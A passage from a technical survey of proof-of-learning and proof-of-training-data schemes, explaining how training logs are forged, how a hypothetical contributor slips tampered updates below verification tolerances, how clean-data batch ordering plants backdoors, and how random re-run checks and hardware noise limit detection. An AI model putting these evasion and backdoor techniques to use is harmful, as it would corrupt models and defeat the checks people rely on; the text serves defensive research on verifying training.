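In the near-zero forgery, $g'$ is almost zero, so the right-hand side is too, and the gap between the checkpoints now counts as a large error. With $\alpha = 1$, this rule rejected both the near-zero forgery and Attack II. In all five runs, it also accepted an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, so slow training alone doesn't trigger a rejection.

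The rule also limits how far the two changes can differ in direction, but $\alpha = 1$ lets two changes of equal length point as much as 60 degrees apart. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the limit to about 6 degrees, which works only if honest noise stays below it. Fang and colleagues don't claim to know the best value, since the noise depends on the machine and the software. Nguyen and colleagues use the same principle in their 2026 scheme, dividing the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, but they tested it only on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

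Adjusting the tolerance does not help detect false segments that nobody re-runs. Choosing segments to re-run at random exposes the blindfold attack almost immediately, because nearly every segment in that forgery is false. Random selection is much less likely to hit one of contributor 7's 10 bad updates among 20,000.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the trainer from predicting which segments will be checked by picking each epoch's segments with a number that didn't exist when the trainer committed to the checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The trainer can then delete the segments that weren't drawn, which saves storage. The researchers acknowledge a weakness when the total number of draws is fixed and the draws are revealed one epoch at a time. Presumably, a trainer who has counted them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

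Committing to the data makes Attack II harder, because the forger has to alter every batch in advance, but it doesn't stop forgeries that use near-zero learning rates, which work with any data. Once the owner has published, timestamps also stop a thief from submitting a new log that ends in exactly the owner's weights. *PoTS* (2025), a protocol aimed at backdoors in language models, has an auditor check individual steps during training, so a forger has no finished weights to work back from.

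### What nobody has proved

All the forgeries so far contain steps that training couldn't have produced. Could a thief do better and construct a genuinely valid log for a stolen model at a discount? If so, having a valid log would no longer show who trained the model first, which Fang and colleagues call *precedence*. They tried three approaches:

- **Reordering the data.** They took each training image in turn and measured whether a training step on it moved the forger's model closer to the stolen one. None did, either from a fresh start or after 200 epochs of training on the stolen model's own answers. A batch's update is the average of its images' updates, so choosing a clever order looks hopeless.
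- **Inventing data.** They adjusted the data to pull the model towards the stolen weights. The ordinary training loss and the distance to the stolen weights tended to move in opposite directions, so improving one made the other worse.
- **Cheating with the optimizer.** They let the forger combine past updates in whatever proportions led towards the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily, but it was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training takes.

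They believe that no practical attack on precedence currently exists, while warning that experiments can't rule one out.

They couldn't prove that the scheme is safe either. They did prove that for any rate at which the verifier wants to accept honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. It also remains unproven that checking a small set of segments is enough to validate the rest, or that having the finished weights doesn't make a valid log easier to produce. They conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning robust.

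### Judging a log without its data

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, tried to classify forgeries instead of patching them one by one. They set aside logs with missing parts or an illegitimate start, which existing checks already catch. A forger can work forwards, choosing a training program and data and then running them, or in reverse, inventing checkpoints and then looking for a program and data to match. The false part can be the program or the data:

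| | False training program | False data |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | Real training with a hidden pull towards the stolen weights | Little reason to try: more risk and no saving |
| In reverse | Invented checkpoints with near-zero learning rates | Invented checkpoints with no matching data, or the stolen model trained back towards a random start |

Jia and colleagues had dismissed the hidden pull because the declared loss function would reveal it. Chang and colleagues take it seriously because they expect provers to submit training code as an executable program, where a verifier might not notice the extra loss term.

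To fool verifiers who never see the data, a forger can train the stolen model back towards a random starting point. The forger trains on wrongly labelled images, adds a pull towards that starting point, and presents the checkpoints in reverse order. Chang and colleagues used this against a 2023 scheme by Yunpeng Liu and colleagues that checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints. They saved a checkpoint every five epochs instead of every epoch and gave the forger the full dataset. The forged and honest logs matched on five properties. The sixth was the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which should be smaller in an honest log, but the forgery scored 0.019 and the honest log 0.021. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with gradient statistics. When fabricated runs replayed genuine statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tried scored them as more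 anomalous than honest runs.

The defence that Chang and colleagues propose relies on honest checkpoints containing information about the training data. Invented checkpoints should contain less, because the stolen weights largely determined them. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(D; T) > I(D'; T')$$

where $D$ and $T$ are the honest data and checkpoints, $D'$ and $T'$ are those of a forger who manipulates the training program, and $I$ measures how much one tells you about the other. Nobody can measure this directly for millions of weights, so the verifier tries to recover the data. It starts with a set of artificial images and adjusts them until training on them reproduces stretches of the log. It then trains new models on those images and tests them on real ones. The log that yields the most accurate models wins.

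The tests covered seven forgeries on three networks and two datasets. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest log always produced more accurate models than the forgeries did. Its relative advantage over the best forgery ranged from 7% (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10) to 41% (ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100). The hidden pull was usually the strongest forgery, since it is real training with one extra term. Smaller image sets could be badly misleading. With 100 images and a small network on CIFAR-10, the honest log's models were only 54% as accurate as those from the best forgery.

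The method also compares rival logs rather than judging a single one, so a forger would presumably win if the real owner never came forward. The inequality depends on assumptions, including that a forger can't easily find data that produce a chosen update. The experiments cover only image classifiers. This test would be unlikely to catch Contributor 7, which trains mostly on real data, because its updates would contain plenty of information about those data.

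### Watermarks in place of re-running

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids re-running training. The prover divides training into stretches and trains a new watermark into the weights during each one. The watermark is a pattern of bits that anyone with the right key can read out. The prover derives it from a hash of the previous stretch's final weights, the stretch number, the prover's identity and a secret number from the verifier. The prover therefore can't begin a stretch before finishing the previous one, and changing an old checkpoint invalidates the watermark that follows it.

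To check a stretch of training, the verifier asks for the checkpoints at its start and end. The verifier computes the expected watermark from the earlier checkpoint, reads the actual watermark from the later one, and tests the model's accuracy. This requires no training data. For a VGG16 image classifier, checking every watermark took 342 seconds, while re-running the log took 24,693 seconds.

Deng and colleagues report that forging a proof by retraining all the weights to replace the watermarks takes 1.1 to 4 times as much work as making an honest proof. Writing false watermarks directly into selected weights took 11 to 345 seconds, but the model's accuracy became erratic and over 90% of the original watermark remained readable. In both experiments the attacker had the checkpoints but not the legitimate keys, so neither covers a dishonest prover, who has its own keys.

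The bigger problem for an open run is that a watermark shows the order in which someone produced the weights but gives no information about the data or the update rule. Deng and colleagues assume that the prover may exaggerate its workload but won't corrupt the training. Contributor 7 could put a valid watermark on a tampered update.

### When nobody has stolen a model

Some recent work assumes a dishonest trainer instead of a thief. In *Training Witnesses*, for example, the trainer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and wants to produce a valid record with false contents. Contributor 7's position is much closer to this trainer's than to a thief's.

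Suppose the organiser of the example run publishes the log, fixes the data and their order in advance, and sets the learning rate and the code. The verifier uses the organiser's copies of all of them. Most of the thief's methods then stop working:

| Method | What the forger must control | Does it work in this run? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | The data | No |
| Near-zero learning rate | The settings | No |
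| Large decoy updates | The settings, and a verifier who ranks by size | No, but small bad updates still escape the ranking |
| Hidden pull in the loss | The training code | No |
| Chosen batches | The data order | No |
| Deviation smaller than the tolerance | Only its own update | Yes |

Even with a fixed dataset, a trainer who chooses which examples go together in a batch can pick a combination whose gradient resembles the one they want. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving that a model has forgotten certain data, prevents this with publicly verifiable random batches. Forgery is still possible when two different examples have nearly the same gradient, because either can replace the other in any batch.

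The last row of the table matters most. Contributor 7 can train honestly, add a small change in a direction it chooses, and submit the result. If the change and the hardware noise together stay below the tolerance $\delta$, the verifier will accept the update even after re-running it. With 20 contributors and plain averaging, each such change moves the shared weights by at most $\delta/20$. But contributor 7 submits 1,000 updates, and changes in the same direction in all of them could add up to $50\delta$ if later training didn't undo them.

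A check that uses a single distance can also miss large changes to a few weights. Suppose noise shifts each of the model's 10 billion weights by 0.000001, giving a Euclidean distance of 0.1. Shifting just 10,000 chosen weights by 0.001 each, a thousand times as much, gives the same distance.

*OVIG* tests this kind of attack in a setting where a company pays an outside provider to train an existing model further and publishes the task beforehand. The attacker knows the verification rule and pushes the model as far towards chosen wrong answers as the rule allows. The attack got past proof-of-learning even when the log had a checkpoint at every step. It could change the targeted answers while leaving the model's overall benchmark scores nearly the same, so ordinary performance tests wouldn't have revealed it.

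To catch faked proofs, *OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights, because operations such as clipping can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. The verifier also looks at how the differences are spread across the gradient instead of reducing them to one number. The limits on acceptable differences come from honest runs on different GPUs. None of the tested attacks succeeded under this rule, including the one designed to evade it.

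That result comes from experiments and depends on someone having calibrated the limits honestly. The protocol also excludes attacks on the optimizer state. This matters for an open run because each contributor keeps its own optimizer state and could submit an altered version to the verifier.

Proof-of-learning originally relied on outsiders not having the intermediate weights, but in a public run anyone can download them. Once the log is public too, having it doesn't prove who did the work, and a contributor can copy someone else's update. Contributors can prevent this by committing to their updates before anyone reveals one, and by including their identity in the commitment.

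A dishonest organiser could also use the thief's methods. It could train a model privately on undeclared data, then invent a public run that ends in the same weights. This would be much harder if the organiser had published the data order and settings before round 1. Contributors' signatures on 20,000 updates would also make it much harder, unless the organiser had also made up the contributors.

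## Can a log show which data were used, and in what order?

Proof-of-learning only aims to stop forgeries that cost less than training, so it offers little protection against an organiser who trains a model privately, invents a public run and doesn't mind paying for training. For example, a developer who has trained on pirated books might spend as much as the original run cost, or ten times that, to produce a log that lists only licensed books.

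Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a protocol that could withstand this a proof-of-training-data. The verifier should accept the log if the prover trained on the declared data, and reject any false dataset that a prover could construct with a feasible amount of computation. This takes two properties:

- *Faithfulness:* if the checkpoints didn't come from training on the declared data, the verifier can tell.
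- *Uniqueness:* the prover can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights through honest training.

Re-running every step would take a great deal of compute. It would test whether the logged data and order produce the recorded weights, but it can't establish that no other log would produce the same final weights. A prover could claim that the finished weights were the random starting point and list almost no data, and the re-run would still match the log.

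Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests to catch provers who misreport a substantial share of the data, but the tests are not a provably secure protocol. They accept that any check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a few swapped examples. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, which is more of a problem for a company with trade secrets than for an open run.

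### Clean data in a harmful order

A correct list of the training data doesn't settle what the model learned, because order matters too. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the weights after $N$ steps approximately as

$$W_{N+1} \approx W_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla \hat{L}_j(W_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} \nabla\nabla \hat{L}_j(W_1)\, \nabla \hat{L}_k(W_1)$$

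where $\hat{L}_j$ is the loss on batch $j$ and $\nabla\nabla \hat{L}_j$ describes how that batch's gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second isn't, because each batch acts on weights that the earlier batches have already moved.

The attacker in their experiments controls only the software that feeds data to the model. It trains a small model of its own on the same batches, uses that model's losses to rank the data, and then sends the data in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest. It either rearranges whole batches or also regroups the examples inside them. The table gives the accuracy of the best model from each run on new data:

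| Dataset | Random order | Batches rearranged | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (text) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The last column understates the damage to the image classifiers because their best scores came from the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data. After that, they did little better than guessing. But reordering whole batches barely affected the text classifier. A short attack can also have lasting effects. A single epoch of low-to-high ordering at epoch 10 left accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 3% lower at epoch 100.

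Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with clean data. This takes more than reordering, because the attacker chooses which examples go into a batch and can repeat some of them. The attacker computes the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, samples 300 batches of ordinary images, and supplies the one with the closest gradient. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger, an attacker who could see the model got it to assign the chosen class to 91% of triggered images, compared with over 99% when the model was trained on triggered images. An attacker who couldn't see the model reached 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. A trigger made of white lines worked much less well for both attackers.

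Nobody inspecting that dataset would find a triggered image in it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. In an open run, this applies to contributors as well as the organiser. If contributor 7 is allowed to shuffle its own portion of the data, it can choose an order that suits it and claim the order was random.

### Deriving the order from the data

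Choi and colleagues take the choice of order away from the prover by computing the random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the data points, $\circ$ means concatenation, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number the prover picks. Public random-number generators turn the seed into both the initial weights and the data order. If the prover changes one character in one document, the seed changes, and so do the initial weights and the whole data order.

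This blocks the rearranged starting weights that Zhang and colleagues used in their forgeries. It also makes it very hard to doctor the data. To design an example that pushes the model in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights at the moment when the model will train on it. Those weights depend on the order, which depends on the hash of the finished dataset, so the forger would have to finish the data before learning what to put in them. The exception would be data that produce the desired gradient at almost any weights, which Choi and colleagues say nobody knows how to make. (Ordinary poisoned documents don't need such precision, so the seed is no defence against them.)

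A prover could search for a second dataset whose random start happens to lead to the same final weights. This is easy with a linear model, because training ends in much the same place from any start. A deep network, however, has many equivalent sets of final weights. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the model's behaviour, and the units in a layer of only 10 can be arranged in 3.6 million ways. Training from a random start is equally likely to end near any of these arrangements, so it should almost never end near the one the prover wants. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues haven't proved.

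The prover can still choose among many orders, because the 32-bit number allows over four billion for each dataset and trivial edits to the data provide more. Choi and colleagues include the number so that developers can repeat an experiment with different seeds. A prover generally has to train with an order for a while to learn its effect, so it probably can't steer a long run this way, but it could try many orders for the first few steps. An organiser could prevent this by committing to the dataset first and then taking the number from a public source that nobody controls, as Nguyen and colleagues do when they choose segments to re-run.

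### Has the model just seen these data?

A fixed order is useful only if the verifier can check that the prover followed it. Re-running segments would do this, but Choi and colleagues found a test that needs much less computation. A model that has just trained on a document predicts it slightly better than similar documents it has never seen. They measure the memorization of a data point $d$ by weights $W$ as

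$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

The memorization of $d$ is the average loss on a validation set $D_v$ minus the loss on $d$. If the average validation loss is 3.20 and the loss on $d$ is 3.15, the memorization of $d$ is 0.05. The validation set consists of the last examples in the seeded order, which the prover must leave out of training, so the prover can't hand-pick it.

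For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, just under one pass through the data, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact data order. Of the versions tested, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the larger ones showed the pattern more clearly. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Seen and unseen text then looked almost alike for the smallest Pythia model, but the pattern remained clear for the largest.

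To check the order, the verifier samples documents from a segment and counts how many show a larger rise in memorization than the median training document. If the declared order were false, about half would, and the probability of 70 or more out of 100 would be about 1 in 25,000. The test can only show which segment a document belongs to. It can't detect the order of the 1,000 batches within a GPT-2 segment, so a verifier would have to re-run the segment to catch a harmful order there.

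A similar count detects missing data. Take the tenth of validation documents with the smallest rise in memorization. By definition, 10% of unseen documents fall below that cut-off, while documents from the segment should fall below it much less often. If the prover secretly skipped half of the segment, that half will behave like unseen text, and at least 5% of the declared documents will fall below the cut-off. The ratio

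$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of the segment's documents below the cut-off}}{\text{share of validation documents below the cut-off}}$$

is therefore an upper limit on the fraction the prover skipped, apart from sampling error. A low value clears the segment, while a high one only means that the verifier should re-run it.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on four kinds of false log:

| False log | Tests that exposed it | Test that missed it |
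|---|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | Weight changes, memorization | |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Memorization | Validation loss |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | Weight changes, re-running | Memorization |
| Declared data left out | Memorization (the ratio $\lambda$) | |

In the gluing test, the log switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped, as in the simple forgery that Jia and colleagues tested, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before the switch. A prover can hide the jump by inserting checkpoints that average the two models, spaced so that the validation loss looks normal. But these averages were not trained on the declared data, and a 1% sample of that data was enough to reveal this.

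Added data are harder to find, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to a single segment. The memorization test didn't detect either addition. In both cases, though, the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and the result of a re-run differed from the recorded checkpoint by more than the normal variation between honest runs could explain. If a prover adds data to every segment, none of them stands out, so the protocol also re-runs some segments at random. Choi and colleagues admit that a prover who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection, and contributor 7's tampering is of that kind.

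In the experiments on left-out data, training skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. $\lambda$ consistently distinguished honest segments from those with even the smallest omission, but it worked badly on the smallest Pythia model. The test also makes it harder to secretly replace declared documents with hidden ones. A prover who does this can keep the total movement of the weights normal, but the missing documents should raise $\lambda$ if there are enough of them.

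Together, the memorization tests add 1.3% to the computation needed for training. For every hundred training examples, the verifier computes four losses, each of which takes about a third as much computation as training on one example, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. This doesn't include re-running segments of the training. Re-running one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6%, so re-running three would bring the total to about 18%.

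In an open run, a verifier needs to apply these tests to each contributor as well as to the shared model. If the log keeps every update, the verifier can add contributor 7's update to the shared weights from the start of the round to recover its local model after 100 steps, then check whether that model has memorized its assigned text. Covenant-72B's organisers rely on much the same effect when they compare an update's benefit on assigned and random data. But the GPT-2 experiments used segments ten times as long, so the signal from 100 steps could be weaker.

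### Denying that a record was used

A prover may also want to show that it *didn't* use a particular record, for instance after someone exercises a legal right to have their data erased. Making a model forget part of its training data is called machine unlearning, and the reliable way to do it is to retrain without those data, which takes a lot of compute. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a developer could fake unlearning with a technique called data forging. The developer keeps every checkpoint but replaces each logged batch that contains the record with a different batch that produces nearly the same update. The record doesn't appear in the new log, and the steps pass verification if the differences are within the tolerance.

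Unlike someone who stole the model, this forger already has a complete, genuine log and only needs to alter a few steps. Thudi and colleagues forged steps by repeatedly sampling batches that left out the record to be hidden, then keeping the batch whose update came closest to the original. On LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, this gave errors of around $10^{-6}$ with 1,000 images per batch. When they sampled from only a sixtieth of the dataset, the errors were still below $10^{-4}$.

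Large batches help because an update is an average over the batch, and averages of large samples resemble each other. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the updates from single examples and $b$ is the batch size, then

$$P\big(\text{a batch's update is at least } \epsilon \text{ from the mean}\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

If the updates from two batches both lie within $\epsilon$ of the mean update, they differ by at most $2\epsilon$. So for any tolerance above zero, if the batches are large enough, either of two datasets drawn from the same source can almost certainly be used to forge a log of training on the other. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a log by itself can't prove that a developer didn't use a record. By the same reasoning, it can't prove that a particular record caused a model's behaviour, unless the training procedure rules out forging.

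Outsiders can often guess that a model trained on a record because the model does unusually well on it, a technique called membership inference. Kong and colleagues showed that the developer can deny this with a forged log that leaves the record out, which they call a proof of repudiation. They could forge such a log for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They couldn't for outliers, presumably because nothing else in the dataset resembles them closely enough.

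Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step, and a verifier can check these conditions efficiently on a checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including ones that the earlier methods would have classed as forgeable. The two sides used different definitions of forgery. Thudi and Kong and their colleagues allowed a small error, while Baluta and colleagues allowed none because small errors grow during training.

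Ordinary hardware makes small errors too, so a forged batch can go undetected in practice if its error can't be distinguished from hardware error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error on four small networks. They used the standard float32 number format and two shorter formats that make training faster but less precise.

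| Format | Examples replaced | Largest honest error | Forging error |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | Whole batch | About $10^{-6}$ | At least 10,000 times larger |
| float16 | Whole batch | About $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | At least 10,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | Whole batch | About $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | About 100 times larger |
| bfloat16 | One in 100 | About $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | Similar, or about 10 times larger |

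A verifier who has measured the noise properly can therefore recognize most forged batches. The last row is the exception, but even there the difficulty of forging changes during training. Once the model predicts a record well, the record's gradient is small, so almost any other well-learned record can replace it. Earlier in training, its gradient is large and good substitutes are rare. In a run with many epochs, the forger has to find a good substitute every time the record appears.

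Training logs for language models may be easier to forge than these experiments suggest. These models often train in bfloat16 with large batches, and a document may appear only once in the run, so the forger needs just one good substitute. This is a guess, though, because the largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than 6 million parameters.

The tolerance is also hard to set. With one graphics card, Suliman and colleagues measured errors of about $10^{-8}$ for LeNet, but an honest log from a different model of card could be off by as much as $10^{-6}$. A verifier who sets the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ will reject honest contributors. In a run like OPEN-1B, whose steps repeat exactly, the tolerance can be zero, so an approximate forgery fails.

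Only an exact forgery, in which different data produce exactly the same gradient, would then pass. Suliman and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks, two different single examples with ordinary class labels never produce the same gradient. Different larger batches can, and sometimes infinitely many do, but they generally don't consist of valid images, whose pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers know of no efficient way to find batches of valid images that produce the same gradient, and they suspect that none exists.

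More recently, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible examples would work as a forgery. Under mild assumptions, the volume of examples whose gradient comes within $\epsilon$ of a target shrinks like

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an example and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change without much effect on the gradient. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $d - r$ is 100, this comes to $10^{-100}$, leaving out constants. A forger would practically never come across such an example by chance and would have to construct one, and Dixit and colleagues expect it to look unnatural enough for statistical tests to flag it. This fits well with the experiments, where natural substitutes usually gave errors that were too large. The volume argument doesn't carry over directly to text, which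 changes a whole word or character at a time.

Committing to the data order before training is a simpler defence. All of these forgeries depend on swapping batches afterwards, which a published order prevents. With Choi and colleagues' seed, leaving out even one record would produce a completely different order, and the recorded checkpoints wouldn't match it. Thudi and colleagues object that a developer who can't alter a log can always write a second one, but in a public run, timestamps would show that the second log was written too late.

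### When nobody can fix the data in advance

Some open runs might let contributors bring their own data. Contributor 7 could then train on hidden text and afterwards search its own library for harmless batches that produce nearly the same updates. The definition of forgery in *zkUnlearner* allows the substitute batch to differ in size from the original, which gives the contributor more options. A contributor with plenty of computing power can keep searching until the deadline.

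As a partial remedy for data that arrive in instalments, Choi and colleagues suggest computing a new seed for each instalment before training on it. In the example run, contributor 7 would publish a hash of its documents at the start of each round, receive a public random number, and train in the order that the hash and the number determine. Each instalment has to be large enough that the contributor can't try every order. Ten batches have about 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can easily list, while a hundred have about $10^{158}$. This procedure stops contributor 7 from choosing the order or swapping documents later, but it doesn't restrict which documents contributor 7 supplies.

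Showing which data were used is harder still in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training text doesn't exist until the current model writes it, so nobody can hash it beforehand, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply. An organiser could still commit to the questions, the scoring program and the random seeds for generating answers, and record the answers as they arrive. Without fixed seeds, contributor 7 could generate a thousand answers with the model and submit only the few that push training in the direction it wants. The submitted answers would all be genuine model outputs. With fixed seeds, a verifier could load the recorded weights and generate the answers again, but rounding noise can change a word, and every later word in that answer may then change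 too.

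## How much of a run must be re-run, and does hardware noise spoil the check?

Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original, so most verifiers will repeat only a sample of its segments. The sample size they need depends mainly on how many segments are false.

### The odds of a random check

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the segments is false, a verifier draws $q$ segments at random, and a false segment always fails when someone re-runs it. Each draw misses with probability $1-f$, so the chance of at least one catch is about

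$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^q$$

If 10% of the segments are false, 10 random draws have a 65% chance of catching at least one, and 29 draws have a 95% chance. The length of the run hardly matters, since 29 draws are enough for 300 segments or 3 million. Random checks therefore work well against somebody who skips a large part of the training to save money.

Random checks work badly against someone who needs only a few false segments. If exactly one segment in a run of 100 is false, a verifier who re-runs $q$ different segments finds it with probability $q/100$, which is the share of the run repeated. A 95% chance of finding it therefore requires re-running 95 segments. The formula would give 299 draws because it allows the same segment to be drawn more than once.

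The example run is closer to this second situation, with 10 bad updates among 20,000. Re-running 5% of the submissions means repeating 1,000 updates, as much local training as one contributor does in the entire run. Each bad update escapes with probability 0.95, so the chance of catching contributor 7 is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to re-run about 26% of all submissions.

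Several verifiers can share this work. In *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning scheme for blockchains, each committee member picks its own random training stages to repeat. Five verifiers who each independently checked 5% of the example run would have about a 92% chance of catching contributor 7.

All of this assumes that contributor 7 commits to its updates before the draw and can't influence the result. If the organiser computed the draw from a hash of the log, contributor 7 could change an irrelevant detail, compute the new draw, and repeat until the draw missed all 10 bad updates. About 60% of draws miss them, so contributor 7 would need fewer than two tries on average. Using a public random number that appears only after the commitment prevents this.

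### Random checks in practice

Nguyen and colleagues tested such checks in SciCheck, a system that lets scientists show their peers that they trained a model as described. The scientist experiments freely, then publishes a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture, settings and procedure for one training run. After each epoch, the scientist publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. Once a later public draw has picked the segments to check, the scientist can delete the other checkpoints, which leaves fewer for anyone who investigates afterwards.

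The researchers trained three kinds of small network, which sorted particle-physics data, told cats from dogs, or compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The verifier re-ran 10 segments of 50 steps from each run. Some dishonest runs flipped the signs of gradients or used corrupted training data. All of these failed, because the tampering affected every segment. Other runs skipped the last part of training and filled the gap with copies of the last genuine checkpoint:

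| Share of training skipped | Runs expected to pass, at most | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst figure, 49%, came from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the verifier's 10 draws included a false segment. In the other, the verifier drew a segment whose first 35 steps were genuine and last 15 weren't. It passed because the error was 58% of the distance the weights should have moved, below the tolerance of 65%. The tolerance was that loose because the GPU didn't give the same result twice for this kind of network. It ranged from 5% to 84% for this network, depending on the verifier's calibration run.

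Re-running the 10 segments took under 1.5 seconds, and deleting the segments that weren't drawn reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The complete procedure still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again. Most of this was for a full reference run, which the verifier used to set the tolerance and to build a statistical test of the gradients. The statistical test seems not to be worth the extra computation when checkpoints are available, since re-running segments without it gave equally good results on two of the networks and slightly better ones on the third.

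Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a single tampered segment, such as one that plants a backdoor, would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being in the sample. They also found that their protocol doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a scientist could commit segments from an honest run and hand in a different model. Comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would prevent this. To stop a trainer from counting the draws and cheating after the last one, they suggest checking every segment independently with the same small probability. They haven't yet built the public ledger, and their experiments drew the segments at the start of each run.

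### Why two chips disagree

Contributor 7 could hide small changes within the tolerance that the check allows for hardware noise. This noise arises because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can vary even on a single GPU.

A GPU can produce different results from identical inputs when parallel groups of threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish, because the order of the additions then depends on tiny differences in timing. These "atomic" additions are common in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the backward pass for attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate words to each other. Identical inputs gave gradients that differed by up to about 0.0002 to 0.0005. Forcing the additions into a fixed order reduced the difference to zero.

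The problem is mostly absent when running a finished model, which doesn't need a backward pass. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results without special settings, provided the chip model, the software, the number format and the way of splitting matrices across GPUs stay the same. A verifier of training could likewise require the original chip model and software, with the atomic additions removed. But then contributors could check only people with matching hardware, and the match might not last. Even a driver update can change the last bits of a result, as Yang, Deng and colleagues point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

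Different chips also split sums differently, and Donaghy and colleagues had to deal with two other differences between chips to make OPEN-1B repeatable. First, some chips multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each operation. Suppose two chips compute $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ to three significant digits. The product is 1.0201. A chip that rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting gets 0, while a chip that rounds only at the end gets 0.0001. Second, they found that Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

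Even when the order of additions is fixed, chips from two vendors can get different sums from the same numbers, according to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026). This happens because newer chips can train with very short number formats, and their makers round the intermediate results differently.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes one way to get identical results on different GPUs. The trainer and the auditor both do the arithmetic with more digits than the model needs, then round after each layer of the network. Two GPUs usually differ only in the extra digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. The trainer also tells the auditor how it rounded, so that the auditor can round the same way.

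Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If one GPU computes 0.1234999 and another computes 0.1235001, rounding to three decimal places gives 0.123 on one and 0.124 on the other. When a value is close enough to the boundary for this to happen, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down. The auditor copies that choice if its own value is also close to the boundary. A third symbol means the auditor should round normally.

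Srivastava and colleagues tested this with three NVIDIA GPU models. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch and continued training GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

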